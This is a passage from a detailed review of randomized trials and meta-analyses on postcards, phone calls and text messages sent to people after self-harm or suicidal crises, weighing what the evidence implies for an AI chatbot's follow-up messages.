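The largest postcard trial took place at a hospital in Tehran that specializes in treating poisoning. Hassanian-Moghaddam, Carter and colleagues randomized 2,300 people over the age of 12 who had been admitted there after self-poisoning. Half received eight greeting cards over a year, plus a ninth on their birthday. Each card had flowers and a different message. After 12 months, a psychologist interviewed participants, nearly always by phone, about the three primary outcomes, which were suicidal ideation, suicide attempts and self-injury.

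Among the 2,113 people who could still be reached, 29.0% of those who got cards had had suicidal thoughts during the year, compared with 41.7% of the control group. In the card group, 3.0% attempted suicide (31 people), compared with 5.1% of the control group (55 people). Rates of self-injury did not clearly differ. Unlike the cards in Newcastle, these seem to have reduced the number of people who made an attempt. At that rate, the hospital would have to send cards to 46 people to prevent one person from attempting suicide.

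Hassanian-Moghaddam found that in the second year, after the cards had stopped, the postcard group's risk was still lower, by 20% for suicidal thoughts and 31% for suicide attempts. There was again no effect on self-injury.

Most of this evidence comes from what people told an interviewer who knew which group they were in. Someone who has received nine kind cards may be reluctant to tell the sender's colleague that the cards didn't help. The records that didn't depend on such answers don't support the benefit. Nine people in the postcard group and seven in the control group went back to the same hospital after an attempt, and official records showed seven deaths from any cause in the postcard group and two in the control group. These numbers are much too small to suggest harm.

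Another weakness is that the researchers could not interview 187 people. The result for suicidal thoughts would hold under almost any assumption about them, but a modest difference between the missing people in each group would remove the result for attempts.

### Young people, Taiwan and the US military

The people in these trials who most resemble chatbot users are probably those Jo Robinson's team recruited in Melbourne. Robinson, Hetrick and colleagues (2009), in *The development of a randomised controlled trial testing a postcard intervention*, set out to enrol people aged 15 to 24 who were at risk of suicide and had sought help from a mental health service that did not accept them as patients. They would get a card every month for a year. The card asked after their well-being but also suggested sources of help and self-help strategies, so it was more than a pure caring contact.

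Robinson's team eventually randomized 165 people. According to *Mechanisms of brief contact interventions in clinical populations*, a review of 20 papers on such programmes, self-harm fell slightly more over 18 months in the group sent cards, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the young people found the cards acceptable, and more than half used the advice about sources of help. The trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect, so it leaves open whether messages help young people whom no service is treating.

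*Employing crisis postcards with case management in Kaohsiung, Taiwan* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2013) compared 373 people who received a crisis postcard after a suicide attempt with 388 who did not. Case managers were already following up these patients. The postcard group made somewhat fewer new attempts over six months, but this difference was not significant either.

Email is closer to what an AI company would send, and it still arrives after someone moves house. Many of Motto's patients changed address repeatedly, and some could no longer be reached. The American psychologist David Luxton led a review of follow-up contacts by post, phone, email and text, *Can postdischarge follow-up contacts prevent suicide and suicidal behavior?* It covered eight original studies and three further papers based on earlier work. Five of the eleven reported a significant reduction in suicidal behaviour,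 four had mixed results and two found no preventive effect. This tally can mislead because several papers about the same patients count as separate successes or failures.

Luxton's team later tested caring emails with US service members and veterans who had been in psychiatric hospital. The emails did not significantly reduce suicides, but this is weak evidence against them because the trial was far too small to detect a plausible effect on deaths.

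### Why the results differ

According to the review of mechanisms, the Christchurch and Kaohsiung teams both attributed their results partly to the treatment and support already available to patients. If that is right, messages help most where patients have little other care. The San Francisco and Tehran trials fit this explanation. Motto's patients in San Francisco had no treatment, and in Tehran more than 70% of the people interviewed had seen no outpatient clinician during the year.

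Carter and colleagues suggest almost the opposite. In Newcastle, every patient had a psychiatric assessment and referral to aftercare, and they warn that postcards might not work at all if they came from "an uncaring, uncoordinated general hospital service". A card from a hospital that treated someone badly could seem false. But Motto wrote to people who had disengaged from the health system, and aftercare in Tehran was poorly coordinated, so messages do not seem to need good surrounding care to work. The evidence therefore favours writing to people with little or no care, including those whom only a chatbot could reach, but only slightly, because both trials have flaws.

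Culture is a weaker explanation. Hassanian-Moghaddam stresses that the Tehran trial took place in a non-Western population, and a card with flowers and a birthday greeting may mean more in some places than in others. But the trial in Taiwan, which is also non-Western, found no clear benefit. The trials also differed in too many other ways, including the patients' age, the number of cards and how outcomes were measured, for anyone to isolate the effect of culture by comparing them.

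The evidence on sex differences is more consistent. In Newcastle, the number of episodes fell by almost half among women over five years but did not fall among men. In Tehran, women who got cards made about half as many attempts as women who did not, while men made about the same number in both groups. However, Carter and colleagues analysed the sexes separately only after seeing a difference, and a direct test at 12 months did not show that the effect differed between women and men. Men also seemed to benefit on other outcomes. Suicidal thoughts fell in both sexes in Tehran. Psychiatric admissions fell by about 30% in each sex in Newcastle, although neither of those two reductions was significant on its own. It is too early to conclude that messages do not help men.

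Both trials also found larger effects in people with earlier suicidal behaviour. In Newcastle, the rate ratio after five years was 0.39 for people with a previous admission for self-poisoning. In Tehran, people who had attempted suicide before made half as many new attempts if they received cards, while the cards made no difference to the others. These results may not justify sending messages mainly to people with a history of attempts. This group has more events to prevent, which makes a real effect easier to detect, but a chance imbalance in this group can also distort the results most, as the Christchurch trial showed. An AI company would also often not know about earlier attempts unless the user had mentioned them.

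Chance could explain much of the disagreement among these trials. Most have confidence intervals wide enough to include both a useful benefit and none, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Together, the six trials of letters and postcards enrolled about 5,200 people over four decades. A company with as many users as OpenAI could randomize enough people at risk within days to learn whether a check-in prevents suicide attempts, but it would need a reliable way to find out who later attempted suicide.

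## Trials of phone calls and text messages

A phone call takes more staff time than a postcard, but the caller finds out how the person is doing and can act on it. A text message costs almost nothing and can invite a reply. Both are more like a chatbot's messages than a letter is.

### A single call

*Effect of telephone contact on further suicide attempts* (2006) describes a trial in which the French psychiatrist Guillaume Vaiva and his team tested a single follow-up phone call. The 605 participants had gone home from 13 emergency departments in northern France after poisoning themselves. One group got the call a month after discharge and another after three months. The caller asked how the recommended treatment was going and adjusted it if necessary. The control group got usual care, which mostly meant a referral back to their family doctor.

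Over 13 months, 23% of the people assigned to the one-month call attempted suicide again, compared with 25% of those assigned to the three-month call and 30% of the control group. Chance could explain these differences. The confidence interval for the one-month call ranged from 2 percentage points more people attempting suicide than in the control group to 15 points fewer.

The calls looked more effective in a secondary analysis, where 12% of the people callers reached at one month reported another attempt, compared with 22% of the control group, a statistically significant difference. But people who pick up the phone and discuss their treatment are probably doing better than people who don't, and the control group included both. The control group's rate also dropped from 30% in the first analysis to 22% in the second, so the two analyses cannot have counted both the same people and the same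 events. The first analysis is more trustworthy because it kept everyone in their assigned group.

More calls have not clearly worked better. Cedereke, Monti and Ojehagen, in *Telephone Contact With Patients in the Year After a Suicide Attempt*, randomized 216 patients to two phone contacts over a year or none. Most patients in both groups kept going to treatment, so there was little for the calls to improve. In Spain, patients who received a crisis session in hospital, a quick psychiatric appointment and a series of calls made fewer new attempts during the year of the calls. According to the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Telephone Follow-up and Suicide Attempts* (2016), they were doing no better five years after discharge than patients who had not been called. The effect of Motto's letters faded similarly.

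### The WHO trial in five countries

The World Health Organization (WHO) tested a longer programme in places where patients already had less care. *Repetition of Suicide Attempts Data from Emergency Care Settings* (Bertolote, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2010) reports on 1,867 people who came to emergency departments after a suicide attempt in Campinas (Brazil), Chennai (India), Colombo (Sri Lanka), Karaj (Iran) and Yuncheng (China). About half received a short educational session and then regular contact for 18 months, and the rest received usual care.

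*A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* reports that significantly fewer people died by suicide, the primary outcome, in the group that received contact. However, the share who attempted suicide again was almost the same, at 7.6% with contact and 7.5% without.

It is unclear why contact would prevent deaths but not attempts. Contact may have led people to seek help sooner after an attempt, so that more survived. Suicides are also so rare that a few deaths could decide the result, even in a trial of this size. The count of attempts may also be wrong. The researchers learned of new attempts through follow-up calls and visits, and people who had been in touch with a health worker for months may have been more willing to report them, which would hide a real reduction in attempts.

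The five sites also had different results, so the average may describe none of them well. *Intervention for suicide attempters* (2011) randomized 680 patients in Chennai to the same programme or usual care, and reports fewer suicides and attempts in the programme group. These are probably the WHO trial's Chennai patients, since the city, programme and 18-month period match, so the result should not count as independent confirmation. If they are, patients who received contact at the other four sites combined must have reported more attempts than those who didn't, because the two groups had similar totals across all five sites.

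### Matching the contact to the patient

Vaiva's team next tried to give each patient whatever had seemed to work best for similar people. *Combining Postcards, Crisis Cards, and Telephone Contact Into a Decision-Making Algorithm* (Vaiva, Berrouiguet and colleagues, 2018) describes the scheme, called ALGOS. People who had attempted suicide for the first time went home with a crisis card that gave a 24-hour emergency number. People with earlier attempts got a call from a psychologist 10 to 21 days after their latest attempt. If the psychologist could not reach them in three tries, or found them in crisis or off their treatment plan, they got four handwritten postcards over the following months.

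Twenty-three French hospitals randomized 1,040 patients to ALGOS or usual care. Within six months, 12.8% of the ALGOS group and 17.2% of the control group had attempted suicide again, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). At 13 months the figures were 20.0% and 24.1%, which was also not a significant difference.

ALGOS was too small, partly because its designers expected too large an effect. They based its size on a fall from 17.6% to 9.6% at six months, using figures from the one-call trial. That fall of nearly half is much closer to the earlier trial's more favorable secondary analysis than to its main one. ALGOS would have needed about 1,000 people in each group, twice as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction observed.

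Vaiva and his co-authors emphasize a combined outcome that did reach statistical significance. Within six months, 19.5% of the ALGOS group and 25.1% of the control group had either attempted suicide again or lost contact with the researchers. About a third of that gap comes from people who lost contact, and the hospital's calls and cards may have made people in the ALGOS group easier to find.

A later analysis, *Combining green cards, telephone calls and postcards into an intervention algorithm* (Messiah, Notredame and colleagues, 2019), separated first-time patients from the rest.

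| Patients | Contact | Another attempt within 6 months | Within 13–14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Crisis card | 6.2% | 9.8% |
| First attempt | Usual care | 13.3% | 19.5% |
| Earlier attempts | Call, sometimes postcards | 17.8% | 28.3% |
| Earlier attempts | Usual care | 21.0% | 28.3% |

In ALGOS, the crisis card seems to have halved new attempts, while the calls made no lasting difference. This makes the trial hard to use as evidence for check-ins, because nobody contacts patients given the card after they leave. The card does roughly what a chatbot does when it displays a crisis line, although the patient gets it in person from a hospital that has just treated them.

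The result for the card is also less certain than it looks in the table. Messiah and colleagues planned this analysis after they knew the trial's main result. They dropped 15 people who turned out to have had too many earlier attempts to qualify, 13 of them in the ALGOS group. This imbalance suggests that staff checked histories more closely in that group. The researchers also set aside 18 people in the ALGOS group who had received a card by mistake despite earlier attempts. A third of these people made another attempt within six months.

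If nobody checked the control group as carefully, some of its "first-time" patients may also have had earlier attempts, which would have raised its rate. Putting the 18 back among the card patients raises their rate to 8.2%. The relative risk (their rate divided by the control group's) then rises from 0.46 to 0.61, with a confidence interval of 0.36 to 1.04. The card may still help, but the interval now includes 1, so the difference could be due to chance.

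The calls were more useful for finding out who was in danger. Of the patients who sounded well and were following their treatment, 23.0% attempted suicide again within 13 to 14 months. The rate was 42.1% among those who were in crisis or had left treatment, even though they got postcards and, if in distress, an urgent appointment. Patients who never answered had the lowest rate, at 17.3%. That figure comes from only 52 people, but it is a reason not to treat silence after a check-in as a sign of danger.

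### Safety plans with follow-up calls

Several newer programmes combine calls with a safety plan, which the patient and a trained practitioner write together. It lists the warning signs of a crisis and what the patient can do to stay safe. *Exploring the experiences of mental health professionals* traces the method to the American psychologists Stanley and Brown, who designed it for emergency departments. They later found that, over six months, patients who received a plan and follow-up calls were half as likely to show suicidal behaviour as patients who received usual care, and more than twice as likely to engage with mental health services. But Stanley and Brown did not assign patients to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

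ED-SAFE, a large study in US emergency departments, has a similar weakness because it did not randomize patients. The departments first provided usual care, then began screening all patients for suicide risk, and later added safety planning and follow-up calls. *Effectiveness of brief psychological interventions for suicidal presentations* describes the benefit as small but meaningful, with one fewer person attempting suicide for every 22 who received the programme. However, changes between phases in local services or in the kind of patient who agreed to take part could have contributed to the difference.

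The best evidence for combining a safety plan with follow-up calls comes from people leaving jail. *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (2025) describes a randomized trial with people at two US jails who had recently attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with some intent to act. One group wrote a safety plan in jail and was offered at least four calls in the six months after release. The researchers counted "suicide events", which included attempts and other suicidal behaviour, hospital stays for suicide risk, and deaths. The safety plan group had 1.82 events per person-year, compared with 3.11 in the group that received enhanced standard care, a reduction of 42% (rate ratio 0.58, interval 0.45 to 0.78).

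Event counts can depend on a few people with many repeat events, as they did in the Newcastle postcard trial. In this trial, the researchers got similar results when they capped the highest counts, which makes the finding stronger than Newcastle's. But they could not separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls. Almost everyone made a plan, and 86% took at least one call, while only 27% completed four or more. A company that copied only the calls could miss most of the benefit if it came from the plan. This trial supports the Jed Foundation's pairing of safety planning with nudges better than it supports nudges alone.

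### Caring texts for soldiers and Marines

Kate Comtois, a professor of psychiatry at the University of Washington, led the best-known trial of text messages, which enrolled 658 US soldiers and Marines at three bases. All had suicidal thoughts when they joined the trial, and 44% had attempted suicide before. Their average age was 25, and 82% were men.

Half of the participants received standard military care alone. The other half received the same care plus 11 texts over a year, the first on day 1 and the next after a week. After that the texts became less frequent, with an extra one on the person's birthday. Participants could reply, and slides that Comtois's collaborators in Idaho presented to the research funder PCORI (2022) list the intervention as two-way texting.

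| Outcome | Type | Texts | Standard care | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current suicidal thoughts at 12 months | Primary | | | No significant difference |
| Hospital stay or medical evacuation for suicide risk | Primary | | | No significant difference |
| Any suicidal thoughts during the year | Secondary | 172 of 216 (79.6%) | 179 of 204 (87.7%) | 0.56 (0.33 to 0.95) |
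| Suicide attempt during the year | Secondary | 21 of 233 (9.0%) | 34 of 228 (14.9%) | 0.52 (0.29 to 0.92) |
| Emergency department visits | Secondary | | | No effect |

If the fall in attempts is real, the military would prevent one attempt for every 17 people it texted, a large effect for 11 short messages. In UW Medicine's press release, *It doesn’t take much for soldiers to feel cared for*, Comtois called the reduction in attempts the most significant finding. The journal article is more careful, describing the results as inconsistent and calling for more research.

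The article's caution is justified. Neither primary outcome improved, and the researchers tested three others. If the texts did nothing, five independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about 23% of the time. Both positive results had p-values of 0.03, so neither meets a common correction for five tests, which requires a p-value below 0.01. Two such results are less likely to arise by chance than one, but people who attempt suicide also have suicidal thoughts, so the second result adds less evidence than it seems to.

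The result for attempts is also statistically fragile. The simple method from the invented trial, applied to the raw counts in the table, gives an odds ratio of 0.57 with an interval of 0.32 to 1.01, which just includes no effect. The published ratio is lower, presumably because the researchers adjusted for other factors. Adjusting is legitimate, but a result that is statistically significant only after adjustment should not be given much weight.

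Only 70% of participants completed the final assessment, so the number of attempts among the other 196 is unknown. The two groups differed by 13 attempts. If dropouts in the text group made 13 more attempts than dropouts in the other group, the difference would disappear, and a much smaller imbalance would make it statistically insignificant. As in the Tehran trial, the researchers relied on participants' own reports of attempts.

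However, attempts matter more than either primary outcome. Suicidal thoughts come and go, so measuring them once after a year could easily miss an improvement. The texts might also have led some people to ask for help, which would keep hospital stays up even as attempts fell. And the Tehran postcards seemed to reduce attempts by a similar proportion. The military trial makes it somewhat more likely that caring messages prevent attempts, but it is far from conclusive. It was a reason to run another trial with attempts as the primary outcome.

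Its participants also differ from many people who confide in a chatbot. Lisa Rapaport reported for Physician's Weekly that all of them had already discussed suicide with a clinician, and that the researchers warned the results might not apply to people who don't seek help.

Enthusiasm for caring contacts exceeds what the newer trials support. *Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design to examine suicide outcomes*, published in September 2026, describes a lower risk of suicide attempts as the most consistent result of caring contacts. Comtois's own group is more cautious. In *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* (2025), Wright, Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that some recent trials were large enough to detect an effect but found no substantial one. On 30 November 2026, UW Medicine's *Suicide intervention effort fails in tribal communities* reported that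 caring messages had not been effective in a large trial in American Indian and Alaska Native communities.

### Automated texts in Sydney

An Australian trial tested messages much more like those a company would send by default. In *Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)*, Stevens, Sperandei and colleagues (2024) enrolled 804 people who had been treated for self-harm at three Sydney hospitals. The text group received nine messages over a year, on nearly the same schedule as the Newcastle postcards. Each message used the person's name, expressed concern and suggested phone numbers to call. Participants knew that the messages were automated and that they could not reply.

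The results closely resemble those from Newcastle. Over two years, people in the text group returned to hospital after self-harm 22% less often than the control group (rate ratio 0.78, interval 0.66 to 0.91). But 24.1% of them returned at least once, compared with 25.3% of the control group, and their first return came no later. Any benefit was therefore fewer repeat episodes per person, and it appeared only among women.

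Stevens and colleagues report 123 fewer hospital visits in the text group, but that group had 58 fewer people. If the 123 is the difference between the two groups' total visits, not adjusted for group size, groups of equal size would have differed by about 80 visits.

Having more people who frequently harm themselves in one trial group than another could have produced this pattern, as it did in Christchurch. The Sydney team sensibly randomized people with and without earlier hospital-treated self-harm separately. This ensured that a similar proportion of each trial group had a history of self-harm, but not that those people had harmed themselves equally often.

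Like the Newcastle trial, the Sydney trial used a Zelen design, but the Sydney researchers left people who refused the messages out of the analysis, while the Newcastle researchers kept them in. Such exclusions can make a treatment look better than it is, but they probably did not here, because the 88 people who refused or did not qualify were, if anything, slightly less likely to harm themselves again. Excluding them may have made the texts look slightly worse.

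Four people in the control group died by suicide and nobody in the text group did. Given the sizes of the groups, all four deaths would occur in the control group by chance alone about one time in 12.

The timing of the messages matters for what a chatbot should do the next morning. The Sydney texts began a month after discharge. Stevens and colleagues cite research in which a third of repeat attempts happened within the first 30 days, and they suggest that future trials start earlier. The military texts began on day 1, but they continued for a year, so that trial cannot isolate the effect of the first message. None of these trials tested early nudges like the Jed Foundation's on their own.

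### One-way and two-way texts

Comparing the military and Sydney trials cannot establish whether people benefit more from texts they can answer, because the trials also differed in country, participants' sex, care and outcome. Two trials at St. Luke's, a health system in Idaho, address the question more directly. Both accept patients from the age of 12, which is valuable because there is little trial evidence on adolescents so far. The closest evidence comes from Robinson's small postcard trial and the Sydney trial, in which the largest age group was 16 to 24.

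The first, SPARC, compares hotline calls with two-way messages. The trial aimed to enrol 1,520 patients who had screened positive for suicide risk in an emergency department or primary care clinic, according to its registry entry, republished on the site Syfrah (2021). Everyone first makes a safety plan or, if their risk is low, a simpler plan for finding support. In one group, a specialist from a suicide prevention hotline then calls on about days 3, 7, 14, 30, 60 and 90. The specialist assesses the person's risk, goes over the plan and refers them to services. Patients can stop the calls or ask for more.

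The other group gets one phone conversation and then 25 caring messages by text or email. Three arrive in the first week, and the messages gradually become less frequent over a year, with extra ones on birthdays and holidays. Recipients don't have to answer, but a specialist replies personally to anyone who does. The primary outcome is suicidal thoughts and behaviour at six months, and the researchers also measure loneliness and whether people attend outpatient appointments.

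SPARC, which compared follow-up texts with calls, finished in July 2024, but its team has not yet published results. The results will show which kind of follow-up works better, but not whether either is better than a safety plan alone, because every group received follow-up. St. Luke's announced in 2023 that initial results from its earlier studies were consistent with texts reducing suicide risk. SPARC was still running then, and its design could not have shown whether texts reduce risk.

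SPRING, the second trial, does have a usual-care group. It was designed to divide 854 people at risk equally between two-way texts, one-way texts and usual care, according to the registry entry on Syfrah (2023). Both text groups get 25 messages in a year. A two-way message might end "Feel free to text me back if you feel like it", and a specialist answers any replies. In the one-way group, the system blocks replies. One of the one-way messages says that the senders and the recipient have never met, but that "we truly value your wellbeing and are thinking of you", and gives the number of the national crisis line.

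The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, which funds SPRING, says the researchers expect both one-way and two-way texts to work better than usual care, and two-way texts to work better than one-way ones. The second prediction matters because, according to the foundation, services typically use one-way texts to save money and effort. The foundation also projects that caring contacts could cut annual US suicide deaths by 10% to 20% if services sent them widely. The text trials can't support that projection, because none has been large enough to measure an effect on deaths.

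SPRING's results are also unpublished, and the registry lists its completion date as March 2026. The results may not settle whether two-way texts prevent more suicide attempts than one-way texts. With about 285 people in each group, the trial would have only about a 60% chance of detecting a fall in attempts as large as the one in the military trial, and the difference between two kinds of text is likely to be smaller. The researchers therefore chose a more sensitive primary outcome, a questionnaire score for suicidal behaviour that includes planning and interrupted attempts, added up over the year. If one-way texts do as well as two-way texts on this score, that would favour simple automated messages. If they do worse, it will remain unclear whether the replies need to come from a person.

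None of these trials included people who had never told a clinician about their suicidal thoughts. A trial that Wright and colleagues began in 2024 may reach some of them. The researchers used social media to recruit veterans and service members experiencing stress or distress, whether or not they had suicidal thoughts, and aimed for 510 participants. Two of the three groups receive 13 caring texts over a year, and the researchers repeatedly ask participants on their phones how they feel. They expect to publish the results in winter 2027.

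## What the trials show when pooled, and what national programmes add

Most of these trials were too small to give a clear answer on their own. A meta-analysis averages the results of such trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Several teams have done this for follow-up after a suicidal crisis, and their conclusions range from no clear effect to half as many new attempts.

### What the reviews found

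The first meta-analysis limited to brief contact interventions appeared in 2015. It covered letters, postcards, crisis cards and phone calls, but not therapy. Across 11 trials with 8,485 people, the odds ratio for any further self-harm or suicide attempt was 0.87, with a confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.04. Most of the apparent benefit came from trials with a high risk of bias, where the odds ratio was 0.52, compared with 0.92 in the sounder trials. The researchers advised against introducing these contacts widely, but thought them cheap and harmless enough to deserve large trials.

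The same analysis found 34% fewer episodes of self-harm per person-year in three postcard trials, in Newcastle, Christchurch and Tehran. This adds little to what the individual trials showed, because about 70% of the episodes seem to have come from Newcastle, and the analysis apparently used the Christchurch figure from before the adjustment that removed the benefit.

In *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues pooled only the six trials they found that followed Motto's model, with 6,218 participants in total. People who received caring contacts were less likely to attempt suicide within a year, but the estimates for suicide deaths and hospital visits were too uncertain to show whether the contacts helped or harmed. They introduce caring contacts as one of the few strategies shown to prevent suicide deaths, but their own pooled result does not support that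 claim.

Quinlivan, Westhead and colleagues (2025), in *Psychosocial interventions for self-harm and suicide prevention in liaison psychiatry*, reviewed 23 earlier reviews of help that general hospitals could offer. One of them, by Azizi's team in 2023, pooled 19 trials of brief contact and found that 4 fewer people in every 100 attempted suicide again. Quinlivan and colleagues rated the quality of that review and most of the others as critically low. The rating is harsh, since a review can lose marks for not listing every study it excluded, but Azizi's team had also not registered a plan in advance. Across all the reviews, safety planning with follow-up had the most consistent link to fewer attempts, while findings for remote contact alone were mixed.

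The most recent meta-analysis is also the most favourable of the large ones. Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, combined 23 trials that counted new attempts over an average of ten months and found an odds ratio of 0.72, with an interval of 0.54 to 0.95.

| Review | What it pooled | Trials (people) | Further attempts or self-harm |
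|---|---|---|---|
| First meta-analysis, 2015 | Letters, cards and calls | 11 (8,485) | Odds ratio 0.87 (0.74 to 1.04) |
| Skopp and colleagues | Caring contacts | 6 (6,218) | Fewer attempts at one year |
| Azizi's team, in Quinlivan and colleagues | Brief contact after an attempt | 19 (13,715) | 4 fewer per 100 people (2 to 6) |
| Homan and colleagues | Brief therapy, contact or both | 23 (part of a review of 9,552 people) | Odds ratio 0.72 (0.54 to 0.95) |

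The University of Zurich's *Brief Interventions Reduce Risk of Renewed Suicide Attempt* interprets the odds ratio as meaning that people were "28 percent less likely" to attempt suicide again, but 28% is the fall in the odds. If 15% of people under usual care made another attempt, an odds ratio of 0.72 would reduce that to 11.3%, a fall in risk of about 25%. A service would then have to help 27 people to prevent one from making another attempt, though the interval around the odds ratio allows anything from 16 to about 160.

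Homan's average does not depend on any single trial, and it barely changes without the trials at high risk of bias. Missing trials are a bigger worry, because small studies with disappointing results often stay unpublished. Homan and colleagues used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many such trials are missing and fills in likely results for them. It added four trials, which weakened the odds ratio to 0.84 (0.61 to 1.15). They reasonably give this result little weight, because the method is unreliable when trials differ as much as these do, but the size of the benefit remains in doubt. They also rate the certainty of the evidence on attempts as moderate in their summary, but rate the evidence across outcomes as low to very low in the main text.

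### Therapy and contact in the same average

Few of the trials in Homan's review resemble a check-in. Seventeen of the 36 tested brief psychotherapy, averaging five sessions of about 80 minutes each. Eleven tested remote contact such as calls, cards and letters, four combined therapy with contact, and four tested something else. Only one trial used digital technology. It tested an online planning sheet, which did not clearly reduce self-harm.

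Brief psychotherapy had the clearest effect, but only on suicidal thoughts. Across ten trials, it lowered scores by 0.18 standard deviations (interval 0.05 to 0.30). This is a small change, which would put the average person who had therapy below about 57% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if therapy had no effect. For new suicide attempts, the nine therapy trials had an odds ratio of 0.75 (interval 0.49 to 1.14), so chance could explain the difference. The four trials that combined therapy with contact had an odds ratio of 0.96, with an interval too wide to be useful.

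The National Elf Service reports that the reduction in risk was largest for brief psychotherapy. The published figures cannot show this for suicide attempts, because Homan and colleagues give no separate estimate for remote contact. They write that no eligible studies were available for one, which is puzzling because their overall average seems to include some. Only 13 of the 23 trials in that average are therapy or combined trials, which leaves ten. Only four trials in the whole review belong to the "other" category, so at least six of those ten seem to be contact trials.

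Both published estimates for attempts are weaker than the overall 0.72, so the remaining ten trials probably had somewhat better results than average, which is mildly encouraging for contact without therapy. But nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from calls and cards, so an AI company could not fairly cite the 28% reduction as evidence for sending messages.

### Why the reviews disagree

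Homan's review leaves out the trials of the San Francisco letters, the Newcastle, Christchurch and Tehran postcards, and the military and Sydney texts. This is probably because it accepted only trials of people aged 18 to 65 who had attempted suicide with some evidence of intent to die. The excluded trials admitted teenagers, people who had harmed themselves for any reason, or people who had only thought about suicide. The rule is defensible, but the newest and most favourable pooled result therefore provides almost no information about the best-known trials of caring messages.

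Quinlivan and colleagues measured how far pairs of reviews relied on the same trials. For each pair, they divided the number of shared trials by the number of distinct trials across both reviews, and they classed 11% to 15% as high overlap. The 2015 meta-analysis drew on 14 trials and Homan's on 36, with six in common, so their overlap is 6 out of 44, or 14%. That counts as high even though 38 of the trials appear in only one of the reviews. Two reviews can therefore seem to confirm each other while counting some of the same people twice, or they can disagree because most of their evidence is different.

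The same trial can be handled differently in two reviews. Homan and colleagues list the WHO's five-country trial but leave it out of their average, because the report they used covered only deaths. The WHO researchers published the data on suicide attempts separately, and attempts were almost equally common with and without contact. Including these data would move Homan's result slightly towards no effect.

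The comparison groups also differ. Two Iranian trials in Homan's review compared phone follow-up with face-to-face follow-up. If both worked equally well, the odds ratio would be 1, which would count in the meta-analysis as no benefit from the phone calls.

*Active contact and follow-up interventions to prevent repeat suicide attempts* reports that follow-up after emergency care halved the risk of another attempt within six months (relative risk 0.48, interval 0.31 to 0.76). This is the most striking of the pooled estimates, but it is based on the least evidence, only two trials with 984 people. One of them tested case management, which involves things a phone notification doesn't do: staff met patients in the emergency department, kept in touch after discharge, encouraged them to stay in treatment and coordinated their care.

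These disagreements are smaller than the headlines suggest. The 2015 estimate of 0.87 lies well inside Homan's interval, so the same real effect could have produced both results. Nearly all the reviews' results are consistent with a modest reduction in attempts. The evidence for that reduction is better when follow-up includes therapy or a safety plan. None of the reviews estimates the effect of messages that software writes and sends, and all of them predate the news that caring messages had failed in a large trial in American Indian and Alaska Native communities.

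### How many people a trial needs

The number of people a trial needs in each group depends on the risk with usual care (p₁), the risk with contact (p₂) and how sure the researchers want to be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided 5% test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The part in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

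If contact reduces the share of people who attempt suicide from 15% to 12%, the square brackets contain 0.1275 + 0.1056 = 0.2331, and the squared difference is 0.0009. Dividing the first number by the second and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 2,000 people per group.

For suicide itself, a realistic starting point is the 1.6% of people treated for self-harm who died by suicide within a year. *The Effect of a Nationwide Aftercare Program for Self-Harm Presentations* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure from an earlier meta-analysis. A broader group of people at risk would have a lower rate, such as 1%.

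| Outcome | Usual care | With contact | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | 15% | 12% | 2,000 |
| Suicide attempt, if half the recipients never read the messages | 15% | 13.5% | 8,500 |
| Suicide, after treatment for self-harm | 1.6% | 1.28% | 22,000 |
| Suicide, in a broader group at risk | 1.0% | 0.8% | 35,000 |

The last trial would need 70,000 people, more than seven times as many as in all 36 trials in Homan's review combined. Pooling trials has not made up for the shortage of participants. The 2015 meta-analysis included 72 suicides and had an odds ratio of 0.58 (interval 0.24 to 1.38). Lin and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis of about 5,200 people, with an odds ratio of 0.74 (interval 0.20 to 2.81). Both results are compatible with a large reduction in suicides and with an increase.

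Trials also need to enrol extra people to allow for dropouts. The trials in Homan's review lost 18% of their participants on average, so a trial that needs 2,000 people per group at the end should enrol about 2,500 per group. The second row of the table matters most for a chatbot, because many users mute notifications or delete the app. If messages help only the people who read them, a trial that counts everybody will find a weaker effect.

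Small trials also overestimate the benefit when they find a statistically significant one. With 200 people in each group, a real fall from 15% to 12% would reach significance only about one time in seven. The observed gap would have to be nearly 7 percentage points, more than twice the true one. If journals publish only the trials that reach significance, a meta-analysis will overstate the benefit however careful the reviewers are.

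### VigilanS in France

National programmes cover far more people than any trial, but they don't assign contact at random. VigilanS brought the French ALGOS scheme of crisis cards, calls and postcards into routine care, starting with six centres between 2015 and 2017. The programme also informs each patient's doctor.

*Outcomes and Cost-Benefit of a National Suicide Reattempt Prevention Program* (Gallien, Broussouloux and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,573 VigilanS patients with the same number of people treated at hospitals outside the programme. Within a year, 14.2% of the VigilanS patients and 20.4% of the others had attempted suicide again or died by suicide. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.62 (0.59 to 0.67), which means these events occurred at a 38% lower rate among VigilanS patients. Gallien and colleagues estimate that each euro spent on the programme saved about two euros in health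 care.

The main threat to this result is selection bias. Patients could decline to join VigilanS, but the comparison group included people who would have declined. Those who accept follow-up may differ from those who refuse it, as in the Korean data on clinic visits.

To reduce this problem, Gallien and colleagues used age, sex, earlier attempts and diagnosis codes to estimate each person's probability of entering the programme, known as a propensity score. They then paired each VigilanS patient with a similar person outside the programme. The pairs were well balanced on the recorded traits. But the researchers had no usable data on psychiatric diagnoses, the severity of people's circumstances or their willingness to accept care, and no information about those who refused.

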